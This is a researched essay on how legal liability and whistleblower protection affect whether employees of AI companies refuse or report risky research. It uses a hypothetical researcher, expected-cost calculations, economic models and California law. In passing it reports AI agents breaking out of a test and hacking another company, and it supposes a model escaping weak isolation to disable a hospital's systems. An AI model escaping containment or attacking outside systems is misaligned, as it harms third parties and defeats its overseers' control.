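# Legal liability and whistleblower protection as incentives for AI company employees to refuse risky research

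## The choice facing an employee who thinks the research is too risky

When an engineer or researcher at a company building the most capable AI systems believes that a piece of work is dangerous, two bodies of law can affect what she does next. Liability law holds people and companies responsible for harm they cause through careless or reckless conduct, usually through damages or fines and occasionally through prison. Whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger, and a smaller set of rules protects workers who refuse to take part in it. Either could make her less willing to carry out hazardous research, though much depends on the details of her position.

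Such doubts have become common inside the companies. In September 2026, a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told The Irish Times about private meetings and encrypted chats on the risks of their work (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Six people said that staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. In November, Axios reported that some insiders wanted new training to stop altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

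### An invented case

Lena is a researcher at a large AI company in California. Her manager tells her to start a reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model is an agent that will work for days on its own, with software tools and some network access. Because of a new internal design, it writes out less of its reasoning in readable text, so the monitoring software that scans this text will catch less. The run will use the same isolation setup that failed to stop an earlier, weaker model from reaching an outside server.

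Lena wants stronger isolation and a month of monitoring tests before the training run starts. Her manager has heard her out but wants to start on Monday. No statute plainly forbids the run. The published safety policy requires a review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but has no rule about starting a training run. Lena joined nine months ago, her first block of stock vests at twelve months, and her employer sponsors her visa.

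Lena is hypothetical, but her situation draws on real events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Three safety researchers told the Wall Street Journal that, before OpenAI fired them, they had raised concerns about model designs that could speed up capabilities and make systems harder to understand or control. Hindustan Times carried the story as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

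### What she stands to lose

Lena's job is almost certainly at-will, which means that either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason at all. This is the default in every US state except Montana. If the company fires her, it does not have to justify the decision. She has to show that it acted for a forbidden reason, and the company can usually offer another one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes this point about a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied that the dismissal was connected to her objection, and according to the paper, almost no one could prove that it was. Courts in many states do allow a public-policy claim, in which an employee sues over a dismissal that violates a clearly established public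 policy. But *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that even with a lawyer's help, an employee often cannot predict whether a court would apply this doctrine to her case.

Much of Lena's pay is stock that "vests", or becomes hers outright, only after she has stayed long enough. She loses any unvested stock when she leaves, so if she were dismissed in month nine, she would lose the same stock as if she had resigned. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of the technology, had worked there for four months and needed six for his shares to vest (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He lost all of them, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Employees ordinarily keep vested shares when they leave, which is why there was such an outcry in 2024 over OpenAI's exit agreements, which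 put those shares at risk for leavers who would not promise silence.

She has also signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to share the company's information with outsiders. Some employers add a non-disparagement agreement, which bars criticism of the company even when it rests on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against whistleblowers, but as LawAI observes, an employee who cannot be sure of winning may keep quiet anyway. Trade-secret law also applies. Since 2016, federal law has protected an employee from suit and prosecution for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Lena cannot count on this exception because she suspects a danger, not a violation.

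Losing her job is worse for an employee on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, because the visa requires a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, and she may have to restart any application for permanent residence made through the company. A wrongly dismissed whistleblower can sue or file a complaint and may eventually win money or her old job back, but such proceedings seldom finish in 60 days.

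### Her six options

Lena can **comply** and start the run. She faces no penalty on Monday, and she stays close enough to the system to watch it. If the run goes badly, she is the person who launched it. Her messages to her manager are evidence that she took care to warn someone, but also that she knew of the risk, and recklessness in law means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

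**Refusing the task** means declining a task or project while still employed. One researcher's refusal may delay the run only until her manager finds somebody else to start it, so its force depends on how scarce her skills are and how many colleagues join her. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that a dozen of them threatening to walk out could make a company negotiate, whatever their legal protections. Lena would have little of that bargaining power if she acted alone. The post also concedes that US labour law protects workers from being fired for acting together over working conditions, but not for striking over a safety issue unrelated to those conditions.

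She can object internally by going over her manager's head to a safety team or senior executives. This is the option with the least personal risk that could still change the decision, because those people can postpone the run. But it puts her name on a complaint. Astral Codex Ten also notes that if she objects openly, gets nowhere and then reports anonymously, the company can guess who the source was.

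She will also have seen OpenAI fire the three safety researchers mentioned above, in October 2026. They say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," an OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An employee in Lena's position cannot check either account, so the firings can discourage her even if OpenAI's is true.

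**Report to an authority.** From here on, whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. An internal objection can therefore be whistleblowing too, but a report to a regulator or prosecutor gives the state information it would otherwise lack, and the company no longer controls the response. The report may not stop the run, because an official has little to enforce if the experiment is lawful. Lena risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other harm done to her because of the report, and possibly a lawsuit over the secrets it contains.

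An employee who goes public can reach a very large audience. Coxon's resignation post on X had drawn more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized him for naming no project that anyone could shut down and producing no emails, screenshots or examples for regulators to act on. That criticism is partly fair, but a confidentiality agreement covers most of the missing material. Lena risks a lawsuit if she describes the run in enough detail to be useful, while a vague warning would be safer for her but easier for the company to dismiss.

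**Resigning** would end Lena's part in the work. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the company moved too fast for that to be feasible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Lena would lose her unvested stock, her visa sponsor and her view of what the company does next. Her confidentiality agreement would normally outlast the job. The experiment would still go ahead unless her departure left nobody able to run it.

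### Why refusing and reporting are different acts

An employee who thinks the research is too risky can report her concerns and leave the decision to someone else, or she can refuse to do work her employer is paying for. Legislators have been more willing to protect reporting, understandably, because a law that protected every sincere refusal would give each employee a veto over any project she disliked.

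California's main whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers reporting and refusal in neighbouring clauses, which Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* reproduces. An employee who reports needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of law, so the statute protects her if she had good grounds but turned out to be wrong. The clause on refusal has no such wording and protects an employee who declines to join in an activity that "would result in a violation". The state's official notice to workers, which the California university CSUDH posts as *Whistleblower Protection Act*, describes the right in the same terms. Read literally, the clause means that an employee who refuses is protected only if she is right about the law.

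California's newer AI statute widens the difference between the protection for reporting a danger and the protection for refusing to work on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees for disclosing catastrophic dangers. The law protects disclosure, so in principle the company could not punish Lena for reporting the run to the state Attorney General but could still fire her for declining to start the run.

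Refusal does have one legal advantage. It reveals nothing to outsiders, so neither her confidentiality agreement nor trade-secret law stands in the way.

### What "risky research" covers

Risky research includes unlawful work, work that breaks the company's own safety commitments, and work that is lawful but still dangerous. An employee's legal position differs greatly across these three cases.

If the run were unlawful, for instance because it involved hacking another firm's computers, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported it or refused to take part.

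Before SB 53, a company that broke its own commitments mainly faced criticism. The law now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to "comply with" it, so breaching the framework breaks state law. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. An employee who reports a breach can invoke section 1102.5 as well as SB 53. However, the company writes the framework itself. It must describe its approach to the topics listed in the statute, but it chooses how strict to be, and it can loosen the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to include promises it made in speeches or blog posts.

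The law gives employees the least protection when their work is dangerous but lawful, as Lena's is. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that users can get effective help from it with biological weapons. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports it to the government. Many of the insiders who signed a 2024 open letter on AI risk were in this position because the dangers they feared, as Sayidali and colleagues put it, "weren't illegal yet".

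SB 53 partly closes this gap. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. Lena's worry is of the right type, but it is much less clear whether she could show reasonable grounds for expecting harm on that scale from one training run. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with a lower threshold, was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

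### The two levers

Legislators who want Lena to think harder before Monday can make complying riskier by attaching consequences to reckless development, such as lawsuits, fines, the loss of a professional licence or prosecution. They can also make the alternatives more attractive by protecting employees who refuse or report and, in some fields, paying those whose reports lead to a penalty.

For both legal liability and whistleblower protection, the evidence must first show that the law affects the individual employee. A fine on the company may never affect Lena, and even when a court holds an employee liable, the employer often pays. A whistleblower statute may not cover her either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it covers, so the law may protect an employee who assesses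 models' risks but not a researcher who trains them.

Even a legal rule that applies to the employee may not change what she does. She may not know the rule exists, may doubt that it would help her in time, or may have been ready to refuse without it.

Legal liability and whistleblower protection could also change Lena's behavior in unintended ways. Fear of personal liability might lead her to refuse the run, but it might also lead her to stop putting her worries in writing or to avoid the test whose result she would rather not know. A safe reporting channel might reveal the danger before Monday, or Lena might file a report, feel that she has done her part, and start the run.

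## What economic theory predicts

Economists would treat an employee's decision whether to refuse risky research as a comparison of expected losses, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An employee who refuses might lose their job, and one who complies might be personally liable for any harm the research causes.

Suppose she refuses. Let d be the chance that the company dismisses her and L the amount she would then lose, mostly salary and unvested stock. She could sue, with a chance w of winning and a sum R to recover if she does. Refusing costs her:

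d × (L − w × R)

Suppose instead that she complies. Let h be the chance that the run causes serious harm, q the chance that a court or regulator then penalizes her personally, S the size of the penalty, and i the share of it that her employer pays. Complying costs her:

h × q × S × (1 − i)

If she cares only about her own finances, she refuses when complying costs more.

### Putting numbers in

The numbers in this example are invented. If Lena refuses to work on the run, she has a 30% chance of being dismissed and losing $2 million. She would then have a 25% chance of recovering $0.8 million in a lawsuit, or $200,000 on average, so the expected cost of refusing is 0.3 × $1.8 million, or $540,000. If she complies, the run has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, in which case she has a 5% chance of a $10 million personal penalty, none of it covered by the company. The expected cost of complying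 is therefore $5,000.

If much better legal protection allowed the employee to recover the full $2 million and raised her chance of winning to 90%, refusing would still cost her $60,000, twelve times as much as complying.

| | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Weak protection, weak liability | $540,000 | $5,000 |
| Strong protection only (w = 0.9, R = $2m) | $60,000 | $5,000 |
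| Certain penalty after harm only (q = 1) | $540,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $100,000 |

Refusal leaves Lena better off only in the last row. If the law merely restored her losses, protection alone would require a better than 99% chance of recovering everything, because such a law can at best make refusal free. An award larger than her loss would also work, and at a 90% chance of winning, just over $2.2 million would be enough. Liability alone would require a penalty above $1.08 billion, or above $54 million if it were certain to follow harm. Both figures would be ten times higher if the company covered 90% of the penalty. With strong protection in place, the original $10 million penalty is enough once the chance of it being imposed after harm exceeds 60%.

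Nobody knows the true values, but there are reasons to think the first set understates the cost of refusing. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), 57–67% of the whistleblowers had suffered retaliation. That is about twice the invented d, although retaliation includes milder treatment than dismissal, and the cases that attract study are probably worse than average. If d were 0.6, refusing under weak protection would cost $1.08 million. Lena may also have no legal claim, because her run breaches neither a law nor a published commitment. In that case, w is zero and refusing costs $600,000.

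The model also leaves out conscience. If c is the amount Lena would give up to avoid taking part, she refuses when c plus the cost of complying exceeds the cost of refusing. This requires a c above $535,000 under weak protection and above $55,000 under strong protection. A colleague with a c of $200,000 would start the run under weak protection and refuse under strong protection. Protection of this kind reduces what employees lose by acting on a reluctance they already feel, whereas personal liability can lead even employees without that reluctance to refuse.

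A company can also influence c. *Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen, 2023) discusses how organizations negate employees' guilt and shame over violations, and how time pressure, narrow targets and a competing "pro-social" norm affect the weight employees give to the law. A Monday deadline is an example of time pressure, and "someone less careful will build it if we don't" could serve as the competing norm.

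### When penalties on employees add something

Liability often falls on the company first, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. A company that expects to pay for accidents already has a reason to make its staff careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that a separate penalty on the employee is therefore redundant unless the state can impose a harsher penalty than the company can.

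In their worked example, an employee can spend $2,000 worth of effort on care, which cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. That reduces expected harm by $15,000, far more than the effort is worth. The firm must pay for any accident, so it wants him to be careful. But it cannot observe his care, and the worst it can do after an accident is withhold his wage of about $32,000. Care lowers his chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to him. That is less than the $2,000 of effort, so he does not take care.

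If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, he stands to lose about $133,000 in an accident. Taking care is now worth $4,000 to him, and he does so. The firm has to pay him a little more to accept the risk of a fine, but its total cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the firm's liability by the amount of the fine, so that the fine and the liability together equal the harm.

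The state can usually take more from an employee than his employer can, because it can jail people who fail to pay a fine, while a company that sues its employee has to find his assets first. Dismissal is often the worst punishment a company has, but it does little to someone who can easily get another job, as many leading AI researchers probably can. Being easy to rehire also lowers L, so a researcher with offers from rival companies loses less by refusing than Lena does.

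Even the state cannot collect more than a person's present and future assets, so a $1.08 billion fine on a researcher worth $3 million would collect at most $3 million. The paper therefore supports imprisonment where its cost to society is low enough. It also recommends holding firms strictly liable (liable for any harm, however careful they were) but penalizing employees only for negligence (failing to meet a set standard of care). An employee who meets the standard then owes nothing, which gives her a sharp incentive to meet it. If Lena's standard were adequate isolation and a month of monitoring tests, she would have a strong personal reason to insist on both.

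In the example, the firm wants care and the employee cuts corners, whereas Lena wants more care than her manager does. The company may believe that she overestimates the danger, it may expect to escape liability, or the possible harm may exceed its assets. If the problem is that it expects to escape liability, Polinsky and Shavell would raise damages so that a firm made to pay for only one accident in four pays four times the harm. That remedy fails once the damages exceed the company's assets. A penalty on Lena might then be useful even though her manager makes the decision, because the company would have to persuade somebody to accept the risk of a penalty.

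### How the company's liability reaches its staff

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe several ways a company's liability can affect its employees' behavior. Most directly, the firm can discipline culpable employees, whom it can often identify more cheaply than the government can. It can also change how it pays employees. Bonuses based on short-run profit encourage them to take risks whose costs arrive later, whereas pay based on long-run profit leaves them bearing a share of any eventual penalty. But if the firm cannot tell who caused a harm, the employee responsible may still get a raise without being blamed.

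Another route is to use what the paper calls an internal gatekeeper, someone who must approve a project. Its examples include rules requiring several managers to help set prices and outside lawyers to review disclosure documents. An AI company worried about liability could give a safety team a veto over training runs and a budget for better isolation. Lena would then have much less need to refuse, because saying no would be the safety team's job, and the chance of dismissal for raising a problem would presumably fall.

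A large penalty on the company does not change the personal terms, q and S, but it could still lower both the risk of the run and the personal cost of objecting to it.

### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. Suppose a month of tests would halve the risk of harm from Lena's run, from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would also leave documents showing that she knew about the remaining risk, which would raise her chance of a penalty after harm from 5% to 20%. Her expected penalty would rise from $5,000 to $10,000, even though the run would be half as dangerous. Summarizing the results in a memo would raise her expected penalty further.

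Liability can discourage companies from looking for misconduct. Monitoring and internal investigation deter some misconduct, but they also make it easier for the authorities to discover the rest. A firm that is liable for everything its employees do may therefore decide that it is better off knowing less. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, named this problem, and Arlen and Kraakman develop it. Bigger penalties do not necessarily help, since they also increase the punishment the firm faces for any misconduct it uncovers. Hamdani and Klement similarly find that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring.

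Arlen and Kraakman favor a high penalty with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that did all three would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, so it would have a reason to prevent accidents as well as to look for them. The equivalent for Lena would be a rule that counted her tests and written warnings in her favor. Without such a rule, a lawyer might sensibly advise her not to run tests or put warnings in writing.

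Personal liability can also drive away the researchers who worry most about risk. Suppose a disaster would carry a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2% faces an expected penalty of $100,000 by their own estimate, while a colleague who puts it at 0.01% faces $500. The more worried researcher has a much stronger reason to quit or never apply, which leaves the research to the colleague who sees no problem with it. Whistleblower laws can have a similar effect through hiring. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, argues that companies may reject productive applicants who seem likely to report them.

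The people who remain may be too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell note that an employee who fears being wrongly found negligent may take more than the proper level of care or avoid worthwhile work altogether. An AI researcher who is penalized for a bad experiment but gets little of the benefit from a good one has reason to turn down both. If the abandoned experiment was a safety test, society also loses what the test would have shown about risks.

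In a model by the political scientist Ting, protecting whistleblowers can reduce how hard employees work. When a manager is inclined to approve projects, this loss of effort may outweigh the value of the whistleblowers' information, and the best policy may even be to ban whistleblowing. Protection is purely beneficial when the manager leans toward rejection. A company racing to release models looks more like the first case, but a warning about a catastrophic risk could be valuable enough to outweigh a large loss of effort.

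### The replacement problem

If Lena refuses, a colleague may take over the work the same afternoon. Her refusal would then cost her $540,000 without reducing the danger, and it would increase the danger if the colleague is less careful.

If twelve researchers can carry out the run and the company needs any four of them, eight can refuse without stopping it. A ninth refusal stops the run because only three people remain.

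Suppose also that the twelve differ in conscience. The least troubled would give up $50,000 to stay out of the run, the next $100,000, and so on up to $600,000. With the original numbers, each refuses only if c is above $535,000, so two refuse and the company continues with the other ten.

Suppose instead that the employees act together. A company that dismisses nine of its twelve qualified people cannot do the work, so assume that the chance of dismissal falls from 30% to 10% for each member of a group that large. Refusing then costs each of them $180,000. Exactly nine of the twelve have a conscience strong enough to pay that, which is enough to stop the run. The people and the law are the same as when the employees acted separately, so the different outcome depends on whether each expects the others to refuse.

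If stopping a run takes nine refusals, employees can make a conditional pledge under which nobody refuses until nine have signed. This protects the early signers from being the only ones to refuse. If exactly nine sign, each signature matters because any one withdrawal lets the run proceed. The pledge is weaker if the company can borrow staff from another team. A tenth signature would also weaken it, by tempting each signer to drop out and let the other nine bear the risk.

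Law can partly substitute for this kind of coordination because it changes everyone's incentives at once. Under the strong protection in the table, refusing costs $60,000, and eleven of the twelve team members would refuse even if each acted alone. Under weak protection, raising the chance of a personal penalty from 5% to 50% would increase the number of refusers only from two to three. These results depend on the assumptions about how much each team member minds the run. If nobody minded it, the team would go ahead however well the law protected refusal.

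### Models of reporting and rewards

Economists have written more about employees reporting wrongdoing than about employees refusing to take part in it. Their models usually begin with an employer who is deciding whether to break the law and an employee who will find out.

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, ask how readily a regulator should pursue tips and how severe the penalties should be. They find that both depend on why people report. As Givati summarizes the model, employees may want to clear their consciences, do what is best for society, or impose costs on the employer. The best policy generally involves neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints is free. If reporting clears Lena's conscience whether or not anyone responds, it lowers c, and she may be more willing to start the run afterward.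 If she wants the best outcome for society, an ignored report gives her no such relief.

That model has no payments to whistleblowers. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) adds them, along with the personal harm that comes from reporting and the possibility of a false report. The more harm a whistleblower expects, the larger the reward needed to persuade her to report. Past some level of harm, however, the best reward is zero. The violation then continues, but society avoids the severe harm that reporting would do to the whistleblower.

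If reporting an unlawful run would cost Lena the same $540,000 as refusing, and one report in ten leads to a payment, she would need a reward of $5.4 million to break even. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects, so at its rates the company's penalty would have to be between $18 million and $54 million. Givati (2017) argues in *Of Snitches and Riches* that rewards should vary with the whistleblower's circumstances, and that young employees at a start-up should receive more than car workers near retirement because they have more of a career to lose.

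Whistleblower rewards paid as a share of the penalty offer nothing to an employee who is worried about lawful work, because there is no penalty to share. They also pay for reporting a violation, so an employee who prevents one by refusing gets nothing. In principle, she could earn more by letting the violation happen and reporting it afterward.

Rewards for external whistleblowing may also change whom an employee tells. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki 2025) distinguishes internal reports, which can prevent a wrong, from external ones, which deter it through the threat of sanctions. In Iwasaki's model, as the external reward grows, the chance of an internal report first rises and then falls. A moderate reward makes the threat of reporting externally more credible, but an excessive one can lead employees to skip the internal report and seek the reward.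 Skipping it could be harmful when a risky run is about to start, because the people who can postpone the run are inside the company.

The risk of false reports also affects how large the reward should be, because a company gains less by obeying the law if a false accusation against it could succeed anyway. Givati finds that the state should at first respond to this risk with larger rewards, because they increase the chance of a true report by more than the chance of a false one and so restore the advantage of obeying. If false reports are likely enough, a reward large enough to deter the employer would attract too many of them, and it is again best to pay nothing. Where the risk of false reports is small, rewards are better than hiring more investigators, because a reward only moves money from one person to another while an investigation uses up real resources.

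In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino study rewards combined with penalties for fraudulent reports. Where retaliation is severe, they find that larger rewards must come with tougher penalties for lying, and that the scheme works only if courts are accurate enough to tell honest reports from fraudulent ones. They also observe that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programs.

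Even without a reward, protection can attract false reports, since an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a complaint to make herself harder to dismiss. *Whistle-Blower Protection* compares protection based on the employee's belief with protection based on the facts. When belief-based protection is easy to get, it brings in more reports, both genuine and fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones weaken prosecutors' incentive to investigate any of them. The stricter, fact-based test reduces this problem, but it would do little to reassure an employee like Lena, who has to decide before anyone knows whether the run is safe.

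## When the law can hold an engineer or researcher personally liable

Three of the invented numbers in Lena's case described personal liability: the chance q that a court or regulator penalizes her after harm, the size S of the penalty, and the share i that her employer pays. Existing law gives a rough idea of all three. For an ordinary researcher in California, q is probably low, S could be ruinous in a civil case, and i is close to 1 unless she believed she was breaking the law.

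### Suing an employee for negligence

An employee who carelessly injures someone is liable even if she was following instructions. Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well as her, not instead of her. The American Law Institute states this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow.

Suppose Lena starts the run on Monday, the model gets out through the weak isolation and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family could sue Lena for negligence, but they would have to prove that she owed the patient a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the death.

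California law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, though courts make exceptions for policy reasons. This duty covers a death much more readily than a purely financial loss. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income alone, so a shop that only lost sales in the same outage might have no claim. Lena must also owe the duty to outsiders, so skipping a step that her employment contract requires would not by itself make her liable to the patient.

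Breach is harder to predict, because a jury would compare Lena with a reasonably careful researcher, and the field has few settled standards for isolating or monitoring an AI agent. The family would point out that the same setup had already failed with a weaker model. Lena would answer that she had asked for stronger isolation and a month of tests, and that her manager had said no. The jury would have to decide whether a careful researcher would have disobeyed.

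To decide causation, California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Remote or trivial contributions do not count, and conduct that made no difference to the outcome usually does not either. Lena launched the run, so she is much more directly connected to the death than the hundreds of colleagues who collected data or built tools. An engineer who sped up the training code a year earlier is unlikely to be held liable. Lena might argue that a colleague would have launched the run that afternoon anyway, but the jury would then have to excuse her carelessness on the assumption that a colleague would have been careless too.

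Individual responsibility is easier to trace in some jobs than in others. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and decided that the suspension was a mistake, although the account contained the names of people he was targeting. If that is true, a single employee made the decision after seeing the warning, and a jury could assess that far more easily than one researcher's part in a training run.

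Claimants still usually sue the company. It has more money, and they do not need to work out which employee was careless, because the company is liable for the carelessness of any of them. Strict product liability, which requires a defect but no carelessness, generally applies to businesses that make or sell a product and not to their employees. Employees are also more useful to claimants as cooperative witnesses than as defendants. Claimants who do sue an employee as well may do so for tactical reasons, since a defendant from the claimant's own state can keep a case out of federal court.

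In California, an employee who loses such a case owes only her own share of the damages for pain and grief, but she can owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings. If the company could not pay, an employee who was 2% at fault could have to cover those bills and earnings in full.

### Lawsuits that have named people at AI companies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, Character Technologies' founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and several unnamed defendants (Tech Justice Law, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*). Garcia alleged that the founders "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the language model, according to the judge's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle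 District of Florida, 2025).

The founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction over people from outside the state did not apply, so she relied on the "alter ego" exception, under which a court can look past a company to a shareholder who dominated it and used it for an improper purpose. In May 2025, the judge denied the founders' motion but let them file it again after 90 days, which gave Garcia time to gather evidence. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law have said the founders are subject to the court's jurisdiction "due to their personal involvement in the product", which goes further than the order did.

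Shazeer renewed his objection, and Garcia's lawyers opposed it in September 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's Senate testimony (2025). The case ended before a court ruled on whether either founder was liable for Sewell's death. ABC 17 News reported that a January 2026 settlement included both founders and that its terms were not available. The founders had raised the same objection to a suit in Texas, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025).

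The alter-ego argument would not work against a researcher who owns a very small share of the company's stock. But a claimant in California would not need that argument, because Lena lives there.

The judge's ruling on Google may matter more to employees. Anyone who substantially helps another's wrongdoing can be liable for it, but only if they actually know about the wrongdoing; reckless ignorance is not enough. The judge found Garcia's allegations sufficient at that early stage, partly because she alleged that Google staff had researched the dangers of its models and described them in internal reports. Garcia could thus use careful employees' warnings against their employer. The same test could apply to an individual accused of helping with a project she knew was wrongful.

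Another set of cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). A claimant can identify unnamed defendants later, so an engineer might not learn that she is being sued until after the company has handed over its emails.

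In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* reported that Altman and "certain employees" had to defend a related federal case brought by Soelberg's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the judge decided only that the federal case could go ahead alongside the one in state court, and made no finding about the individuals.

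Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Tech Times' *Florida OpenAI Lawsuit Names Sam Altman Personally in First State Case* (2026) describes this as the first attempt by any state or federal government to hold an AI company's chief executive personally liable for harm to users. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, told reporters that Altman had been "very central" to pushing the most harmful features, and the complaint accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" (International Business Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman, Accusing Company of Prioritizing Profits*). OpenAI replied that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards (KSAT, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, 2026). Uthmeier made a new filing in the case in late September, seeking to stop OpenAI's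 development work (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on Altman's own liability, but they show whom claimants name and why. Adams's estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", and Florida accuses him of ignoring warnings from inside the company. A researcher's written objection therefore helps to shift blame to her superiors, though it protects her less if she then does the work herself.

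### Who pays

In California, the employer usually has to pay for a lawsuit like the one against Lena. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code (2026) requires an employer to indemnify an employee for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing her job or obeying the employer's directions. This applies even if the directions were unlawful, unless she "believed them to be unlawful" when she obeyed. Another section of the code voids any agreement to waive this right.

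Suppose Lena thinks the run is dangerous but legal. If she obeys an order to carry it out, the company must cover her losses, even if a court later decides that the run was illegal.

Now suppose she reads the company's published safety framework and concludes that the run would breach it. Under SB 53, the company must follow its framework, so she emails her manager that the run would be illegal. The manager tells her to go ahead, and she does. Her email is good evidence that she believed the direction was unlawful, so she may have to pay the damages herself.

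A colleague with the same suspicion might decide not to open the framework. The exception depends on what an employee believed, not on what she could have found out, so the colleague would probably keep the indemnity that Lena lost by checking.

In the earlier calculation, Lena refused when protection was strong and the penalty was certain, because refusing cost her $60,000 and complying cost $100,000. That result depended on her paying the whole penalty herself. If the company covered more than 40% of it, complying would be cheaper, and section 2802 normally requires the company to cover all of it. Personal liability would then deter only employees who believe they are breaking the law.

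It is reasonable to make those employees pay, because the law is meant to encourage them to refuse. But an employee who mistakenly thinks the run is illegal could lose her job without a remedy if she refuses, because section 1102.5 is worded narrowly on refusal. If she obeys, she could lose her indemnity under a literal reading of section 2802, because the exception mentions only her belief. A court might read that section more generously, and California Labor Code section 2800 (2026) gives her another argument. It requires an employer "in all cases" to cover losses caused by its own lack of ordinary care, with no exception for what the employee believed.

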